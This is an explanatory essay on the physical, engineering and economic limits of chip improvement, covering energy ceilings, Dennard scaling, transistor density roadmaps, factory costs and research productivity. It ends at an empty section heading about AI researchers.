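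Atoms set a firmer limit on size. Silicon's crystal pattern repeats about every half nanometre, and in a very small transistor a few missing atoms can change how it behaves. Lloyd noted in 2000 that two more decades of exponential improvement would bring computers down to the scale of atoms, but transistors on the H100 are still about 100 nanometres apart on average. Ho and colleagues put the smallest possible transistor at 2.5 to 15 nanometres across, which would allow 44 to 1,600 times as many as on the H100 in the same area. At Moore's pace that is 11 to 21 years of growth. The industry's 2022 roadmap projected far less growth, with the spacing between gates shrinking only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, less than one doubling of density.

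Manufacturers can also build upwards. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that in June 2026 IBM announced a chip that stacks transistors vertically, fitting nearly twice as many into a given area as its 2-nanometre chip of 2021. IBM calls it a "sub-1 nanometer" chip, but such names now refer to a generation of manufacturing, or process node, rather than a physical size. That increase took five years, and IBM expects products in another five at the earliest.

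Shrinking makes transistors faster, but not wires. The delay along a wire is proportional to its resistance times its capacitance, the amount of charge it takes to raise its voltage. If a wire's width, height and length all halve, its resistance doubles and its capacitance halves, so the delay stays the same. A wire that still crosses the whole chip gets slower, because it gets thinner but not shorter. Markov reported that a signal could no longer cross a chip in one clock cycle, and that 50% to 80% of the gates in high-performance chips were repeaters.

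Signal travel time also limits how much adding processors can speed up a job. In t time steps, a signal on a flat grid can reach about t² processors, each of which can do at most t operations. Together they can do about t³ operations, so a job of T operations takes at least about T^(1/3) time steps, however many processors the grid has. A job of 10²⁴ operations would need at least about 10⁸ time steps. In three dimensions, the exponent falls to 1/4 and the minimum to 10⁶. Markov credits this result to a 1988 paper by David Fisher and considers it one of the few reasonably tight limits. It applies only to the speed of a single job, so an owner with many separate jobs can still run them side by side.

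Heat removal limits how many transistors can work at once. A chip's power use grows with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage. In the mid-2000s, voltages stopped falling in step with transistor size. Packing transistors more tightly now concentrates the heat, so designers have to leave part of the chip idle. Lowering the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut the energy used per switch about twelvefold. Markov took 0.2 volts as the practical minimum for transistors, but circuits run slowly near that voltage.

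### How much room is left

Ho and colleagues combined several of these limits into one estimate for CMOS, the standard type of silicon circuit. They added the energy lost in switching transistors to the energy lost in charging wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

They assumed 4-bit numbers, which take little energy to multiply and which some AI systems can use. N is both the number of transistors switched and the number of wires charged.

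| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | earlier estimates for reliable switching |
| N, switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | a bare multiplier at the low end, with control circuits at the high end |
| C, wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | between a tenth of today's value and today's value |
| L, average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | five times the spacing between gates |
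| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | leakage and errors at lower voltages |

The lowest value of Q is about ten times the Landauer limit because a bit has to hold its value reliably. Random thermal motion can push a bit over an energy barrier of height E, and the chance per attempt is e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of kT ln 2, the chance is one half, which makes the bit useless. With a barrier ten times as high, the chance is 1 in 1,024, and with a barrier sixty times as high, it is about 1 in 10¹⁸.

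At the midpoints of the ranges (on a logarithmic scale), transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. An estimate that covered only transistors would therefore miss half the cost. Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges many times and got an average ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. After adjusting for 16-bit numbers, that is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The uncertainty is wide, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. (The paper gives the Landauer limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but the slip is small beside ranges this wide.)

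This ceiling also limits price-performance. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If the hardware became free, computing would be about 11 times cheaper. If efficiency then rose 207-fold, computing would be about 2,300 times cheaper than in 2023. Beyond that point, it could get cheaper only if electricity did.

In what they called a rough research note for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and colleagues estimated that chip efficiency could improve by about two orders of magnitude within the current paradigm, and by about six if chips approach the Landauer limit. They took the figure of two from Ho and colleagues, so it isn't independent support for that estimate. They also estimated that better software could add about 13 orders of magnitude to AI's effective computing power, and that building more chips could add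 another five with energy captured on Earth. If these estimates are roughly right, AI could keep improving for some time after chips stopped getting more efficient.

The ceiling for silicon also depends on which designs are included. Ho and colleagues left out reversible circuits, optical connections, analogue computing and designs that compute inside the memory. These exclusions matter because, according to Markov's review, engineers have often passed a supposed limit by dropping one of its assumptions. For example, in ordinary optics a lens can't focus light to a spot much smaller than the light's wavelength. For the 193-nanometre lasers that print chips, the smallest feature should be about 69 nanometres wide. Manufacturers nevertheless used those lasers from the 45-nanometre node down to the 14-nanometre node, partly by distorting the pattern so that the blurred image came out right.

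Some limits did hold, and Markov recalls that the industry once expected processors to reach 10 gigahertz at the 45-nanometre node, but they stayed at 3 to 4. He argues that a limit is only as strong as its assumptions, and that the limits with the fewest assumptions are usually too loose to matter. He notes that published bounds from basic physics would allow Moore's law to continue for another 150 or 600 years, while the industry's consensus in 2014 was 10 to 20, for technological and economic reasons.

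Even the tightest energy estimate gives only a rough date for reaching the ceiling. A 207-fold improvement is 7.7 doublings. If efficiency doubles every two years, as Epoch AI found for leading AI hardware, conventional chips would reach the ceiling around 2038. With the doubling time of 2.7 years that Ho and colleagues cite for graphics chips, they would reach it around 2044. One standard deviation of uncertainty about the ceiling widens the range to 2034 to 2050. The ceiling would not apply to a practical reversible chip.

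## Measurement: clock speed, transistor counts and energy use of real chips

Any estimate of when chips will reach a ceiling depends on how fast they improve, and that pace has already changed for some quantities, most clearly for clock speed. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at up to 740,000 ticks per second, and its fastest chip of 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, or 3.8 billion ticks per second. Clock speed thus doubled every 2.7 years on average for 33 years. At the same pace, a chip of 2026 would run at more than 1,000 gigahertz. Typical processors still run at 3 to 4 gigahertz, and the fastest desktop chips pass 6 only in short bursts.

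### Dennard scaling

Much of the rise in clock speed depended on Dennard scaling, a rule that IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues published in 1974. Under this rule, if manufacturers shrink transistors and lower their voltage by the same factor, a given area of chip produces the same heat even though it holds more transistors.

The rule follows from the power that a transistor uses when it switches:

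P = C × V² × f

C is the transistor's capacitance, V is the supply voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second. Suppose every dimension shrinks by a factor k, including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate. Capacitance is proportional to the gate's area divided by that thickness, so it falls by k. The transistor can also switch k times as fast. The table shows how the heat changes if the voltage also falls and if it doesn't.

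| Quantity | Voltage falls by k | Voltage stays fixed | Voltage and clock speed stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance, C | 1/k | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage, V | 1/k | 1 | 1 |
| Switches per second, f | k | k | 1 |
| Power per transistor, C × V² × f | 1/k² | 1 | 1/k |
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | k² | k² |
| Heat per unit of area | 1 | k² | k |

Shrinking transistor dimensions by a factor of about 1.4 doubles the number of transistors per unit of area. After three such shrinks at a fixed voltage, a chip of the same size would give off eight times as much heat. If the clock speed were also held fixed, the chip would give off 2.8 times as much heat, which would still be a problem if it was already hard to cool.

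Voltages stopped falling because transistors leak. A transistor turns on when its gate passes a threshold voltage, but some current flows even below it. At room temperature, the gate voltage has to drop by at least 60 millivolts to cut that current tenfold. This minimum depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't lower it. VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026), a preview of a chip-engineering conference, describes an experimental IBM transistor that needs about 70 millivolts. Lowering its threshold by 0.2 volts would let through about 700 times as much current when it is off. If designers keep the threshold high, they have to keep the supply voltage well above it, or the transistor switches slowly.

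The Shape of Code, a blog about software and hardware data, fitted two curves to the energy a single transistor uses per switch. That energy first fell by about 41% a year, halving every 1.3 years, and later by about 20% a year, halving every 3.2 years. The blog attributes the slowdown to the difficulty of lowering voltages below one volt.

Dennard scaling explains only part of the rise in clock speeds. Between 1971 and 2004, the features on chips shrank from about 10 micrometres to 90 nanometres, a factor of 111. Dennard scaling predicts that clock speed would rise by the same factor, but it rose about 5,100-fold. Most of the remaining factor of 46 came from faster types of circuit, designs that did less work in each tick, and higher power. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) reports that processor power rose from a few watts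 in the 1980s to between 100 and 200 watts. By the mid-2000s, chipmakers could no longer use extra power to raise clock speeds.

Clock speed is a real example of what critics of extrapolation warn about. It grew exponentially for three decades, then stopped growing within a few years. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) describes a "power wall" at about 4 gigahertz and recounts that Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004.

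### Several cores in place of one fast one

Makers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. AMD introduced a dual-core chip in 2005, and chips with 16, 32 or more cores have since become common.

Over a moderate range, a chip that runs more slowly can also run at a proportionally lower voltage, so its power use falls with the cube of its clock speed. A core at 80% of full speed uses 51% of the power. Two such cores use about as much power as one core at full speed but can do 1.6 times the work.

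They can do so only if the work divides. If a fraction s of a program has to run one step after another, n cores speed it up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. A program with s = 10% runs 7.8 times as fast on 32 cores and can never run more than ten times as fast on any number of cores. Katti and colleagues report that the speed of a single core on a standard benchmark rose nearly a thousandfold between the late 1980s and 2010 and has been essentially flat since. This slightly overstates the slowdown, because newer cores finish more instructions per tick, but the slowdown was still large.

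Computers kept getting faster at work that can be split across many processors. The fastest supercomputer performed about 60 billion FLOP per second in 1993 and 1.7 × 10¹⁸ in 2024. *High-Performance Statistical Computing (HPSC)* (2025) gives the doubling time over this period as 1.5 to 2 years, but the two end points imply about 1.3. Part of this growth came from building bigger machines, so it overstates how much the chips improved. Most of the arithmetic in AI can also be split across processors, so the clock-speed plateau held back AI much less than it did ordinary programs.

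### Whether transistor counts have slowed

Transistor counts kept rising after 2004. Our World in Data found that they matched the pace of Moore's law, but the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey found that they fell behind it. In October 2026, *What's next for computing?* (Koomey 2026) presented the first public results from a database of processors that Koomey's firm had been building with colleagues at MIT. The results cover CPUs (general-purpose processors) from 1975 to 2025.

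Koomey took the geometric mean (an average on a logarithmic scale) of each year's transistor counts and fitted a straight line to those means. By this fit, the counts took longer than two years to double. Small differences in doubling time compound, so after fifty years a count that doubles every 2.25 years is about one-seventh as high as one that doubles every two.

Koomey concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". A single straight line fitted to fifty years of data can't establish that, because it gives only one average rate. A transistor count that had doubled every 2.25 years from the start would also fall short of Moore's law without ever having slowed. Growth has slowed only if the yearly means rise less steeply in recent years than in earlier ones.

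The choice of chips could explain much of the disagreement. A yearly average includes small, cheap processors as well as the largest ones, so it can fall behind the record transistor count if makers start to sell more small designs. The record has stayed close to Moore's pace. The 4004 had 2,300 transistors and Apple's M3 Ultra of 2025 has 184 billion, a doubling every 2.03 years. But the M3 Ultra is two pieces of silicon joined together, and counting only one gives a doubling time of 2.11 years.

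The choice of which chips to include affects other measurements too. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years. Earlier analyses covered more makers and kinds of chip, and treated the special circuits for AI arithmetic separately. Their yearly growth rates were 26 to 37 percentage points lower, equivalent to a doubling every 2.2 to 3.1 years. The narrower set is arguably better for estimating what most AI companies can use, but it is a poor guide to computers in general.

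### What a "2-nanometre" chip measures

Chip features have shrunk much more slowly than the names of manufacturing processes suggest. Until the 1990s, the number in a process's name roughly matched the size of a feature on the chip. After that, companies kept multiplying the number by about 0.7 for each new generation, because reducing both length and width to 0.7 of their old values halves the area.

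Engineers also use two other measurements, gate pitch and cell height. Gate pitch is the distance from the middle of one transistor's gate to the middle of the next. Cell height is the perpendicular dimension of a standard cell, the small block of transistors from which designers build logic circuits. Multiplying the two gives the area of a slice of logic one gate pitch wide. In May 2026, imec, a Belgian research institute that works with most of the large chipmakers, published a roadmap for logic chips. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) gives these figures for it. N2 is the current 2-nanometre node and A3 is a future 0.3-nanometre one.

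| Measurement | N2 | A3 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size in the name | 2 nm | 0.3 nm | 6.7-fold |
| Gate pitch | 48 nm | 39 nm | 1.2-fold |
| Distance between wires | 22 nm | 12 to 16 nm | 1.4- to 1.8-fold |
| Cell height | 132 nm | 50 nm | 2.6-fold |
| Area of a slice one gate wide | 6,336 nm² | 1,950 nm² | 3.2-fold |

If the names N2 and A3 were real lengths, area would shrink 44-fold between them. The measured reduction is 3.2-fold over five generations, so density rises by only about 27% per generation.

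Even the companies that use the names sometimes confuse them with sizes. A page from IBM Research about IBM's 0.7-nanometre chip, the stacked design of June 2026, says that a red blood cell, at 7,000 nanometres wide, is about 10,000 times larger than "one of these new nodes". That is true only if something on the chip measures 0.7 nanometres. The wires on it are just under 18 nanometres apart, according to IBM Research's *What is a nanostack?*

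### Memory cells that barely shrink

A processor also needs memory on the chip, called SRAM, so that it doesn't have to wait for data from elsewhere. SRAM has shrunk less than logic in recent generations. At the 2026 conference, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, presented 2-nanometre SRAM that holds 37.4 million bits per square millimetre, according to the VLSI Symposium. Each bit, with its share of the supporting circuits, therefore takes up the area of a square 163 nanometres on a side.

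A standard SRAM cell has six transistors. Four of them form two inverters, circuits that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, and this loop holds the bit. The loop is reliable only if its two halves are well matched. In very small transistors, a few misplaced atoms can make one half stronger, so that the bit flips when the processor reads it. Logic has also become denser because designers found ways to fit each cell under fewer wires. SRAM gains less from this because engineers had already packed its cells as tightly as they could.

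The transistor density of a whole chip grows more slowly when its memory shrinks less than its logic. If memory takes up half of a chip and only the logic doubles in density, the chip shrinks to three-quarters of its old area rather than half.

IBM (2026) says that its new chip design makes SRAM 40% smaller, which would be a large step after several small ones. The chip could also be up to 50% faster or up to 70% more energy-efficient than IBM's 2-nanometre chip of 2021. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that these speed and energy figures are projections from research, and that the chip can't achieve both gains at once.

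### Energy efficiency and magnetic storage

The end of Dennard scaling also slowed the growth of energy efficiency, though far less abruptly than it stopped the growth of clock speed. Koomey's law is the observation that computations per joule double at a steady rate. Katti and colleagues give the classic doubling time as 1.57 years, which multiplies efficiency 83-fold in a decade. *Computing Scaling Laws*, an online essay, gives 2.6 years, which multiplies it 14-fold, and says that efficiency kept growing, but more slowly, after Dennard scaling failed. Better chip designs, including circuits specialised for one kind of task, help to sustain this growth.

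Katti and colleagues expect efficiency to level off soon because they estimate that conventional circuits need at least about 100 femtojoules per operation. In 2023, the H100 used only about seven times that much. They cite Ho and colleagues in support, but the average efficiency ceiling in that paper leaves roughly 30 times more room for improvement.

Growth in magnetic storage slowed more sharply. Under Kryder's law, named after Mark Kryder of the disk maker Seagate, the amount of data per square inch of hard disk grows exponentially. The usual long-run figure is about 40% a year, or a doubling every two years, and growth was even faster around 2000. Seagate could fit one terabyte on a platter of a desktop drive in 2011 and three by January 2024, an increase of about 9% a year, or a doubling every eight years. At 40% a year, a platter would have held about 70 terabytes by then.

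Heat was the main obstacle. A disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains, and a smaller bit needs smaller grains to remain readable. The energy needed to flip a grain is proportional to its volume. If that energy is 60 times kT, the scale of random thermal motion, and the grain has a billion chances per second to flip, it will keep its state for billions of years. Halving the grain's width and length cuts the energy to 15 times kT, and it then flips within a few milliseconds.

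A material that is harder to magnetise solves this problem, but an ordinary recording head can't write to it. Seagate therefore heats each spot with a laser during writing, which briefly makes the material easier to magnetise. The three-terabyte platters of 2024 use this method, while the best conventional platters of 2022 held 2.2 terabytes. Growth thus sped up again after a decade in which disks could easily have seemed to be at their limit.

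### Nanosheets, backside power and chiplets

Engineers have several ways to fit more transistors on a chip without moving the gates much closer together. Chips that use some of these methods are on sale, while other methods exist only as prototypes or plans.

A nanosheet transistor has a stack of thin horizontal sheets, with the gate wrapped around all four sides of each one. This reduces leakage more than a FinFET's gate, which covers only three sides of its fin. Designers can also make the sheets wide for speed or narrow to save power. TSMC has mass-produced 2-nanometre nanosheet chips since the last quarter of 2025, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026), and five factories were due to increase production in 2026.

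In most chips, current enters from the top and passes through 15 or more layers of wires before it reaches the transistors. It loses energy on the way, and the power wiring takes up space that signals could use. Backside power delivery thins the silicon wafer and brings the power in from underneath. Digital Citizen's *TSMC's A16 node brings backside power to its Angstrom era chips* notes that Intel already uses this method in its 18A process. TSMC scheduled mass production of its version, A16, for the last quarter of 2026, and products that use it should follow in 2027 or 2028.

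TSMC's A16 process is a modest advance on an improved version of the company's 2-nanometre process. It fits 8% to 10% more onto a chip and runs 8% to 10% faster at the same power. A16 comes about a year after the first 2-nanometre chips, but Moore's law would require 41% more transistors each year.

Chiplets are smaller pieces of silicon that work together in one package as if they were a single chip. Together they can cover more than the 858 square millimetres or so that chip-printing machines can expose at a time. The H100 already covers 814, so Nvidia built its next generation, Blackwell, from two pieces, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain. Smaller pieces are also less likely to contain a defect. With an average of one defect per ten square centimetres, 45% of 800-square-millimetre pieces would be free of defects, compared with 67% of pieces half that size.

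Chiplets raise the number of transistors in a package but not the number per square millimetre. A Blackwell package has 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as the H100, which had 80 billion about two years earlier. Each of Blackwell's two pieces of silicon has 104 billion, only 1.3 times as many as the H100. Whether Moore's law appears ahead of schedule or nearly stalled therefore depends on whether one counts transistors per package or per piece of silicon.

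### Stacked transistors

The next large gain in density is supposed to come from stacking transistors. Nearly all logic circuits use two types, n-type and p-type, which switch on at opposite signals. The two types need different materials, so manufacturers must leave a gap between them when they sit side by side. Nelson Felix of IBM Research said "We are running out of tricks" to bring them closer together. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, stacks one type on the other, with a thin insulating layer in between. Intel's experiments suggest this would shrink logic circuits by 30% to 50%.

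Researchers have built stacked transistors at realistic sizes. In June 2026 Samsung presented some with a gate pitch of 42 nanometres, compared with 48 nanometres in current 2-nanometre logic. Each transistor in the stack had three nanosheets because, as Samsung's *From GAA to 3D Stacked FET* explains, a small transistor with too few can't carry enough current. Intel showed working inverters at 45 nanometres. EMSNow's *The 2025 IEEE International Electron Devices Meeting To Showcase Latest Technologies* lists a larger circuit from TSMC, a 101-stage loop built from stacked transistors.

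Building a circuit of a few hundred transistors is still far from building a processor with tens of billions. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* reports that a new way of connecting the lower transistors from the back of the wafer raised the share that survived manufacturing from 45% to 85%. That is good progress for a laboratory, but if failures are independent, only about 20% of circuits that need ten such transistors would work.

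Development has also been slow. According to TechInsights' *IBM's NanoStack Transformational or just another CFET*, the French laboratory CEA-Leti first proposed the CFET around 2006. IBM gave up on the standard version in 2024 in favour of its nanostack, which offsets the upper transistors like bricks in a wall. IBM still needs bonding materials that carry heat away, better ways to inspect the buried layers, and design software that can handle them.

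Predicted dates for the CFET have changed. One earlier imec plan, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*, put it at the 1-nanometre node in 2028, and another put it around 2032. The 2026 plan puts it at the 0.7-nanometre node in the early 2030s, where imec lists it as one of several options.

Stacking transistors in pairs can at best double density, and only once. To continue at Moore's pace by stacking alone, makers would need four layers two years later, eight two years after that, and more than a thousand after twenty years. Memory makers already stack hundreds of layers. Kioxia and Sandisk bonded two blocks of flash memory with 218 layers each and are aiming for more than 1,000. But most flash cells are idle at any moment, whereas logic switches constantly, and its heat has to escape through the same surface however many layers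 there are. Heat per unit of area, the problem that ended the growth of clock speeds, therefore rises with the number of layers unless each switch uses less energy.

### What the roadmap implies

imec's plan can be turned into a growth rate. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, gives the date for A3. A 3.2-fold increase in logic density between 2026 and 2038 is 1.7 doublings, or one every seven years. At that pace density grows 2.7-fold in a decade, compared with 32-fold under Moore's law.

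Even this growth depends largely on stacking transistors. imec measures cell height by the number of wires that fit across a cell, and it expects stacking to reduce that number from 4.5 to 3. Without stacking, density would grow only about 2.2-fold by 2038, doubling every 11 years. Shrinking the gate pitch contributes little, and TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) reports that gate pitch will run into fundamental limits after about 2030.

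These figures probably understate how many transistors a future chip will hold. imec also expects makers to build chips from several tiers of silicon after 2030, using the most advanced process for logic and cheaper ones for memory and power circuits. Two tiers of logic hold twice as many transistors as one at the same density. imec wants to put more memory into the layer of silicon that connects the chips in a package, too. It expects the memory density there to rise from about 40 to 300 million bits per square millimetre by around 2041, doubling roughly every five years.

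The plan is fair evidence that the old pace is over, because it comes from an institute with strong reasons to be optimistic. It is weaker evidence of a limit on density, because density would still be rising in 2038 and fewer than two doublings aren't enough to show where growth will level off. The slowdown matters for forecasts that rely on shrinking alone, since ten doublings would take seventy years instead of twenty. Denser circuits also help buyers less if each transistor costs as much as before, and that cost can't be determined from measurements of size.

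## Economic data: factory costs, research effort and prices

The cost of a transistor depends on how much it costs to process a given area of silicon and on how much of that area the transistor takes up. The economist Kenneth Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, writes this as

cost per transistor = (processing cost / area of defect-free silicon) × (area / transistor)

Until the mid-1990s, chipmakers introduced a new manufacturing process about every three years, and each one halved the area of a transistor. Processing costs per unit of area rose slowly, partly because chipmakers occasionally switched to larger wafers, the silicon discs on which many chips are printed at once. The cost of a transistor therefore fell by about 21% a year. When new processes began to arrive every two years, the decline sped up to nearly 30% a year.

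The economic objection is that makers will stop shrinking transistors once the next step costs more than it earns, even if physics allows it. If processing costs rise as fast as transistors shrink, each transistor costs the same as before. The industry last switched to larger wafers around 2002. It expected to switch again around 2012 but never did.

### Factories and lithography machines

Rock's law is the observation that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years. Moore named it after Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2025). According to an article on the industry forum SemiWiki, a factory cost about $4 million around 1970, and a modern one costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more. The same article puts the cost of Samsung's project in Taylor, Texas, at $25 billion.

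The cost of a chip factory grew from $4 million to $15 billion in 54 years, doubling every 4.5 years, which is close to Rock's law. After inflation, the doubling time is about six years. A modern factory processes more and larger wafers, so the cost per chip has risen much less than the cost per factory.

Much of the money goes on lithography, the printing of patterns onto silicon. In 1957 workers painted wax masks by hand with camel's-hair brushes that cost ten cents. Leading factories now use machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength than the light from 193-nanometre lasers. The consultancy BCG put the price of these machines at more than $150 million each. The newest type, which collects light over a wider angle and can print finer lines, can cost more than $400 million, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (2026).

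Rock's law didn't stop transistors from getting cheaper, because density grew faster than factory costs. Suppose a factory's output of wafers stays the same. If the factory's cost doubles every four years and density doubles every two, the factory cost per transistor halves every four years. But imec's roadmap implies that density will double only about every seven years. If factory costs kept doubling every four years, the factory cost per transistor would then rise by about 8% a year.

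Rock's law may not continue either. If it did, the cost of a new factory would rise from $20 billion to $640 billion in twenty years, and companies would build one only if they expected enormous sales. TSMC's capital spending is already typically 30% to 50% of its revenue, according to Conversable Economist.

### From two dozen makers to three

About two dozen companies could make chips at the leading edge in the early 2000s. In 2012 Intel predicted that only Intel, Samsung and TSMC would sell enough by 2016 to justify investing in the most advanced factories for logic chips. The prediction was about two years early, because GlobalFoundries, an American contract manufacturer that took over IBM's chip business in 2015, competed at the leading edge until it abandoned its 7-nanometre process in August 2018.

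TSMC was already mass-producing 7-nanometre chips, so physical limits can't explain that decision. Thomas Caulfield, who ran GlobalFoundries, said most of its customers had no plans to use 7-nanometre chips. Demand for 14- and 16-nanometre chips was half that for the older 28-nanometre ones, and Caulfield thought demand might halve again for 7-nanometre chips.

Customers stay with older processes because new ones have high fixed costs. Printing a chip requires a set of masks, the patterned plates that light shines onto or through. Flamm reports that a set cost $450,000 to $700,000 at the 130-nanometre node in 2001 and $10 million to $18 million at 14 nanometres. A $14 million set adds $2,800 to the cost of each wafer in a run of 5,000 and $140,000 in a run of 100. Processing a wafer costs roughly $6,000 to $10,000.

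Design costs also grew. An advanced chip cost less than $30 million to design in 2004, $170 million in 2010 and $270 million in 2014. If moving from the 2010 process to the 2014 one saves $5 per chip, a customer has to sell 20 million chips just to recover the extra $100 million in design costs. Companies with smaller orders often do better with an older process. Flamm notes that chipmakers were adding capacity for 200-millimetre wafers, which leading factories no longer used.

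The next generation of chips can be unprofitable for most companies but still profitable for a few. When a maker drops out, its customers can move to the remaining ones, which helps those makers cover their fixed costs. In 2026, Intel, Samsung and TSMC were still the only established makers of leading logic chips, although Rapidus, backed by the Japanese government, was trying to join them. With so few makers, problems at one company can hold back a large part of the market. Intel's 10-nanometre chips, for example, came five years after its 14-nanometre ones instead of the usual two.

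### Whether transistors still get cheaper

Intel gave the most optimistic figures for the cost of a transistor. In 2015 it told shareholders that between 2002 and 2014 its processing cost per unit of area had risen 2.5-fold, while the area of a transistor had fallen by about 96%. The cost of a transistor had therefore fallen by about 89%, or 17% a year.

Flamm found that these figures conflicted with ones Intel had shown in 2012. A transistor at the 22-nanometre node cost 89% less than one at 90 nanometres in the 2012 figures, but only 74% less in the 2015 figures. The 2012 figures also showed the decline in cost slowing after 2007, while the 2015 figures showed it speeding up at the newest node. Flamm thought Intel had probably switched to a theoretical measure of density that ignored the extra space taken up by wiring.

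Intel also forecast that its 10-nanometre process would lower the cost of a transistor by another 41% in 2017, but the process arrived in late 2019. Even if it met the cost target, the delay reduced the annual decline in cost from 21% to just under 10%.

From about 2012, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which design chips and pay others to make them, complained that their manufacturing costs were falling more slowly or not at all. Nvidia and AMD skipped a node and made graphics chips on the 28-nanometre process for five years. Samsung's head of foundry marketing said in 2015 that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nanometres. Intel and its rivals could both have been right, because Intel made hundreds of millions of processors a year from a few designs, so its mask costs per chip were tiny.

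According to the most recent figures, from the blog Live in the Future, a TSMC 2-nanometre wafer costs $30,000, 50% more than a 3-nanometre wafer, but holds only 15% to 23% more transistors in the same area. If so, buyers pay 22% to 30% more for each transistor. That would fit Hutcheson's reason for giving up on Moore's law, but TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, and these figures are estimates.

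A price isn't a cost, either. TSMC made record profits in the second quarter of 2026 and couldn't meet demand, so part of the increase is probably profit margin. A post on SemiWiki attributes another part to TSMC's expansion in Arizona, where it plans to spend $165 billion and where production costs more than in Taiwan. Moving production raises costs once, whereas a rise in the cost of shrinking recurs with each new process. (The post also calls this the first major node at which transistors became more expensive, which overlooks the increases of the 2010s.)

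A transistor that costs more may still be better value, because it can be faster or use less energy. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that shrinking transistors no longer reliably makes them cheaper. Some companies found this more than a decade ago.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Staying on the curve "doesn't get any easier", wrote Moore in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, a paper of 1995. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tried to measure how much harder it had become. They treated growth as the product of two quantities:

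growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" takes its growth rate from Moore's law, under which transistor counts grow by a steady 35% a year (measured on a logarithmic scale). It estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing total research spending at the main chip companies by the wage of a skilled worker. This number was 18 times as high in 2014 as in 1971. Since the growth rate hadn't changed, research productivity must have fallen to one-eighteenth of its 1971 level.

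An 18-fold rise in research effort over 43 years is a doubling about every ten years. Moore's law continued partly because the industry kept raising its research spending, which it could do because its sales were also growing. If the relationship held, another twenty years at the same pace would require about four times as much research effort. If research effort stopped growing, transistor counts could still rise, but by a smaller percentage each year.

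In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues objected to how Bloom et al. counted ideas. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage to a chip's transistor count. It rose about 64,000-fold if each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, because a chip gained over a million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971. Transistor counts can't show which kind of idea engineers were finding.

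This is a good objection to the paper's title, but it matters little for forecasts of computing. A forecaster who extends an exponential curve needs to know how much effort each further doubling takes, and Guzey and colleagues accept that the answer doesn't depend on how an idea is defined.

Guzey and colleagues' objections to the count of researchers matter more. Large chip companies also pay for research unrelated to shrinking transistors. When Bloom and colleagues corrected for this with patent data, the increase in research effort fell from 18-fold to eightfold. Guzey and colleagues then showed how further assumptions could remove the rest. If half of the remaining research concerned other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells, the increase would be fourfold. If the average researcher had also become a quarter as productive because the best people had moved to software, there would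 be no increase.

Guzey and colleagues offered this as a hypothetical and thought it very unlikely that the true number had stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues replied by asking whether anyone really believed that as many researchers of equal quality worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. They also argued that dividing research spending by wages already corrects for talent, since less able researchers earn less and so add less to spending. Guzey and colleagues answered that pay may not track ability closely enough.

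There is some evidence that the average ability of researchers has fallen as their number has grown. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites 2024 work by Ekerdt and Wu on why each extra researcher adds less. One reason appears to be that researchers duplicate each other's work, but Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of this apparent duplication effect to a fall in average ability, because the most able people tend to go into research first. The reason hardly matters for the economic objection, since a company that needs four times as many people because they are less able still has to pay them.

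A newer study of companies in general, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), found instead that patents per unit of research were rising. But firms with the same growth in patents were growing more slowly than before. Patents may therefore have become easier to get without becoming more useful. The chip estimate avoids this problem because it measures output by transistor count.

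### Whether AI can supply the researchers

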